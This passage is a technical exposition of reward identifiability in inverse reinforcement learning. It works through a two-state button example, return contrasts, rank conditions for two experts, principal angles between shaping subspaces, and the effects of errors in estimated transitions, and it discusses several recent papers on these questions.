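For the joint model with A's and B's features, the null space is the line through (1, −1, 0, −2). The flat direction is (1, −1), so the data fix the sum θ_A + θ_B at 2.197 but neither weight separately. With the four indicators as features, the flat directions are all of U, and the data fix two combinations of the four rewards:

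r(1, move) + r(2, stay) − 2 r(1, stay)

r(2, move) + r(1, stay) − 2 r(2, stay)

If the matrix is too large to decompose, one can use the Hessian instead, which gives the same answer. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) computes the Hessian's image once, from simulated runs of an agent that chooses actions uniformly at random. One computation is enough because the flat directions do not depend on the weights. The method then projects the recorded feature averages onto that image. This prevents sampling noise from pushing the estimate along a flat direction, which is what happened with the lucky run with the unreliable button.

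### Return contrasts

Each of the two combinations above is a return contrast, the difference between the returns of two courses of action from the same starting state. Suppose the agent moves from state 1 to state 2 and stays there. It earns r(1, move) once and then r(2, stay) with discounts that sum to ½ + ¼ + … = 1. If it stays in state 1 for ever, it earns 2 r(1, stay). The first combination is the difference between these returns, and the second is the same comparison starting from state 2. Shaping adds η(start) to both returns, so it cannot change the difference.

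Every reward that fits the expert equals log π plus a shaping term. Its contrasts are therefore those of log π, which an analyst can calculate from the action probabilities without choosing any features:

| Contrast | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| From state 1: move to 2 and stay there, minus stay in 1 | log ¾ + log ¾ − 2 log ¼ | 2 log 3 ≈ 2.197 |
| From state 2: move to 1 and stay there, minus stay in 2 | log ¼ + log ¼ − 2 log ¾ | −2 log 3 ≈ −2.197 |

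With 100 recorded presses in each state, the standard errors are about 0.41 and 0.34.

The same method works in any decision process. One picks a reference action for each state. For every other action, one compares following the reference actions from the start with taking that action once and following the reference actions forever after. This gives |S|(|A| − 1) contrasts, one for each independent probability in the policy, and every other contrast is a weighted sum of them.

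Economists get these numbers when they set the payoff of a reference action to zero. With "stay" as the reference, they are the entries of B's reward. The value of going to state 2 for good instead of staying in state 1 is therefore 2.197, but it is an assumption that this number also measures how much the expert enjoys pressing the button.

### Testing a feature list

Each feature has contrasts too, and the contrasts of a weighted sum of features are the same weighted sum of the features' contrasts:

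| Feature | Contrast from state 1 | Contrast from state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In state 2 (A's) | 1 | −1 |
| B's feature | 1 | −1 |
| Landed in state 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Pressed move | 1 | 1 |
| Pressed move in state 1 | 1 | 0 |

A feature list can fit the expert only if some weighted sum of its features has contrasts 2.197 and −2.197. "Pressed move" cannot do this with any weight, because its two contrasts are always equal. With 100 presses in each state, the estimated contrasts would differ by about 4.39, with a standard error of 0.67, so the analyst could safely reject this feature.

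A's and B's features have identical rows, so A and B always fit or fail together. The row for "landed in state 2" is twice the row for "in state 2", so a list containing both has a flat direction. The rank condition requires the vectors of contrasts for the different features to be linearly independent.

### Shaping the features and changing the start

An analyst can also add shaping terms to the features and refit. The weights should stay the same, but the reward changes, and so can any conclusion that depends on more than the contrasts. For example, adding the shaping term with η(1) = 0 and η(2) = 1 to A's feature again gives a weight of 2.197 and a perfect fit. But the reward for pressing "move" in state 1 drops from 0 to −1.099, and the predicted chance of state 2 in the swapped world rises from 75% to 96%. Since all the rewards that fit differ by shaping terms, trying different potentials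 covers all of them.

If the weights do change, the feature expectations or the transition model is wrong. Suppose the expert keeps its usual action probabilities, but "move" in state 1 fails one time in ten without the analysts knowing. A's discounted feature count is then 0.701 and B's is 0.799, although the two must be equal in the analysts' model. A fits a weight of 1.71 and B fits 2.76, and this difference reveals the error in their transition model.

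Analysts can refit the model from a different starting state without new recordings, because they already have estimates of the action probabilities. This is the test that "pressed move" failed earlier. A realizable model's weights do not change, so A and B both pass. The test is convenient in large problems, where listing the contrasts would take a lot of work.

### Recording the expert in a second world

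To separate A from B, the analyst needs the same expert in a world with different shaping terms. With the buttons swapped, the shaping terms have entries

(η(1) − ½η(2), ½η(1), η(2) − ½η(1), ½η(2))

If these equal the entries of a shaping term in the original world, all the potentials must be equal, so the two worlds share only the constants.

In the joint model, the odds that the soft-optimal agent heads for state 2 are

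original world: exp((θ_A + θ_B)/2)

swapped world: exp((θ_A − 3θ_B)/2)

Data from the original world fix one combination of the weights, and data from the swapped world fix another. If the expert's odds are 3 to 1 in both worlds, θ_B = 0 and A is right. If they are 3 to 1 in the original world and 1 to 27 in the swapped one, θ_A = 0 and B is right. Even a million presses in the original world would not favour either A or B, but if A is right, three presses in the swapped world typically favour it by about 340 to 1.

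The second world also allows a test of whether one set of rewards explains both sets of recordings. In the swapped world, the contrast from state 1 is r(1, stay) + r(2, move) − 2 r(1, move), and the one from state 2 is r(2, stay) + r(1, move) − 2 r(2, move). Adding these to the two original contrasts cancels every reward, so the four contrasts must sum to zero if the same four rewards apply in both worlds.

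Rewiring the buttons cannot separate a reward for landing in state 2 from a reward for being there, because at γ = ½ a reward of x for each landing is equivalent to 2x for each step in the state, whatever the buttons do. Separating them requires an expert with a different discount factor, since at γ = 0.9 the equivalent reward is x/0.9 for each step.

### Two experts and linear features

The rank test that Rolland and colleagues give for two experts with a shared linear reward uses the matrix

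| | | |
|---|---|---|
| E − γ₁P₁ | E − γ₂P₂ | 0 |
| E − γ₁P₁ | 0 | Φ |

A null vector of this matrix consists of a potential for the first world, a potential for the second and a vector of weights. The top row requires the two potentials to produce the same shaping term, up to sign, and the bottom row requires that term to be a weighted sum of the features. A null vector therefore describes a change in the reward that the features can represent and that leaves both experts' behaviour unchanged. If the matrix has full rank, 2|S| + d, no such change exists, so the two experts' behaviour together determines the reward exactly.

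For the joint model and the two wirings, the matrix has 8 rows and 6 columns, and its rank is 6, as required. Neither world alone would be enough, because the original has the flat direction (1, −1) and the swapped world has the flat direction (3, 1). With the four indicators, the rank is 7 out of 8, so the reward is unique up to a constant.

Rolland and colleagues first tested the condition for unrestricted rewards, which requires the two shaping matrices, placed side by side, to have rank 2|S| − 1. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was the required 35 every time. The condition also held in a 100-cell grid where the agent slipped with probability 0.4 in one world and 0.2 in the other, and they recovered the reward up to a constant.

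Predicting behaviour in a third environment may require less than this. If every shaping term common to the first two environments is also a shaping term in the third, all rewards that fit both experts predict the same behaviour there. In a windy grid with 400 states, the wind was an exogenous variable, so the reward could not be unique. After four experts with different wind distributions, further experts added nothing, and the recovered reward produced the right policy under a wind distribution that none of them had faced.

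The last experiment by Rolland and colleagues uses the linear theorem. A firm has capital k and productivity z, and chooses an investment rate a, so its next capital is k′ = (1 − δ)k + ak, where δ is depreciation. The three features are output, the capital left after depreciation, and investment ak. The true weights are 1, 1 and −1. With 400 states, the matrix had rank 803 = 2 × 400 + 3, and they concluded that the reward was exactly identifiable.

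I doubt that the recordings fixed all three weights. Take capital itself as the potential. The shaping term is

k − γk′ = (1/(1 − δ) − γ) × (capital left) − γ × (investment)

which is a weighted sum of the second and third features. It does not involve productivity, so it is a shaping term for both experts if they differ only in how volatile productivity is, as in the unrestricted version of this experiment. The rank should then be at most 802. The extra unit of rank probably comes from rounding capital to a grid of 20 levels, unless the two experts also differed in some other way. The ambiguity matters for interpretation. If γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, for example, the weights (1, 0, 3.26) fit both experts as well as (1, 1, −1) does, so the recordings would not even show whether the firm finds investment costly.

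### How different must the second world be?

The rank condition either holds or fails, but finite recordings can only show that an expert is approximately soft-optimal for some reward, so the recovered reward can be badly wrong even when the condition holds. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two experts, each earning 1 for every step in a good state and 0 in a bad one. In the first expert's world, the next state is bad with probability 3/4, whatever the expert does. In the second's, that probability is 1/4, except that one action in the bad state raises it by a small β. The rank condition holds for every β above zero. Yet the negative of the experts' reward explains the first expert's behavior perfectly and the second's almost perfectly, because neither has much influence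 over the next state. In a third world, where the agent does control the next state, an agent trained on the negative reward falls short of the best achievable value by about 4.81.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the principal angles between the two shaping subspaces. Principal angles generalise the angle between two planes. The first is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The first angle is always zero here because both subspaces contain the constant vectors. The second is zero exactly when the subspaces also share a non-constant vector, so the rank condition holds exactly when the second angle is above zero, however small.

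| Second world | Rank (3 needed) | Second principal angle | Gap between A's and B's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Move" in state 1 fails one time in ten | 3 | 1.4° | Under 3 points |
| Buttons swapped | 3 | 53° | 71 points |

Their theorem covers a reward under which both experts are within ε̂ of optimal. In any other environment, the policy trained on that reward falls short by at most ε̂/(c·sin²(θ₂/2)), where c is a constant and θ₂ is the second principal angle. Other things being equal, the guarantee is about 1,250 times weaker for the faulty button than for the swapped buttons. This is in line with the number of presses in state 1 needed to tell A from B, which is about a thousand times larger with the faulty button.

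A second theorem covers the approximate case, which their 2023 paper left open. When a reward learned from one expert is transferred to another environment, the error depends on the fit and on the largest principal angle between the two environments. Small angles therefore help a reward transfer to a similar environment but make it harder to learn which reward is right.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the first theorem in a windy grid, using one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind. They varied the wind strength from 0.01 to 1 and the number of demonstrations from 1,000 to a million. Stronger wind increased the second principal angle, brought the recovered reward closer to the expert's, and improved the resulting policies under a south wind and in a windless grid with reassigned actions. However, with the usual entropy, the theorem's bound grows exponentially in 1/(1 −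 γ), and they say that ε̂ must be very small before the guarantee becomes useful. An analyst can still use the angles to compare candidate environments when the bound is too loose to be useful.

### Choosing which worlds to record

When demonstrations are hard to collect, an analyst would like to know which environment to record next. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that a learner who can impose any transitions on a fixed set of states and actions can recover the reward as far as theory allows, with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. The freedom to choose matters, because the guarantee is weaker without it. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) bounds the total number of mistakes made by a learner who cannot choose its tasks, but this bound does not guarantee that the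 learner finds the expert's weights.

Villin and colleagues' method chooses from a fixed list of worlds. It first records in each world in turn, then repeatedly picks the one whose Hessian has the most curvature in directions where the accumulated recordings have little. The error across the listed worlds falls roughly as one over the number of recorded runs. A world outside the list has a second error term from directions that are flat in every listed world, and more recording in those worlds does not reduce it.

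They tested this on simulated experts with 20 states and 5 actions, using an indicator for every state and every action, and scored the learned rewards on 1,000 unseen worlds. The table shows the worst shortfall in value, multiplied by 100, after 100 runs:

| How the runs were collected | Ten very different worlds | Ten worlds of mixed similarity |
|---|---|---|
| One world only | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Each world in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
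| Active choice after recording in turn | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |

When the worlds are all very different, most of the gain comes from using more than one, and choosing them carefully adds little. Careful choice matters more when some worlds are nearly identical. In a test with 100 random mazes, choosing mazes actively from the start took 20 runs to do as well as recording them in turn did with 100. The active method often picked mazes with no route to any goal. An expert that wanders at random in such a maze shows that every cell it can reach has the same reward.

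The experts in these experiments were soft-optimal by construction, and the learner knew the transitions and the entropy weight. If the assumed entropy weight is wrong, Villin and colleagues' guarantees gain an error term proportional to the expert's suboptimality under the assumed model.

### When the transitions are only estimated

Every check so far uses the transition probabilities P. Cao and colleagues note that these can also be learned from the recordings if every state-action pair keeps recurring. But if the expert rarely takes an action, the recordings provide little evidence about where it leads, and the contrasts involving that action depend on this information.

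Small errors in P change the contrasts only slightly. If "move" in state 1 fails once in a hundred presses and the analyst does not know it, the analyst gets a contrast of 2.197 when the correct value is 2.186. An error of the same size can change the result of the rank test from fail to pass, as in the earlier example where a logging error produced a unique weight of −100.

Rolland and colleagues give a margin of safety for two experts. It uses the second smallest singular value of the matrix formed by placing the two estimated shaping matrices side by side. This value measures how close the matrix is to losing another unit of rank. The true matrix also passes the rank test if the value exceeds ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor, where ε bounds the error in each action's transition matrix. In the two-state world, the threshold is ε. The singular value is 1 for the swapped buttons,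 so even crude estimates are enough. It is 0.028 for the button that fails one time in ten, and the analyst would need roughly 900 trial presses of that button alone to estimate its failure rate accurately enough. Cao and colleagues recommend checking the ratio of the largest singular value to the second smallest, because a large ratio means that small errors in the estimated policies and transitions cause large errors in the reward. The ratio is 2 for the swapped buttons and about 80 for the faulty one.

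If the analyst knows nothing about P, only log π is left, and it predicts behaviour in the recorded world alone.

The calculations also assume that the expert knows P. Suppose A describes the expert correctly, but the expert does not know that the buttons have been swapped. It keeps pressing the same buttons with the same probabilities, so it now heads for state 2 only one time in four. The analyst, who thinks the expert knows, solves θ_A + θ_B = 2.197 and θ_A − 3θ_B = −2.197 and gets 1.099 for both weights. Yet the four contrasts sum to zero, the fit is perfect in both worlds, and the two-expert rank condition holds. The estimated reward is log π plus a constant, because a myopic agent that cares only about the buttons would also behave the same way under any wiring.
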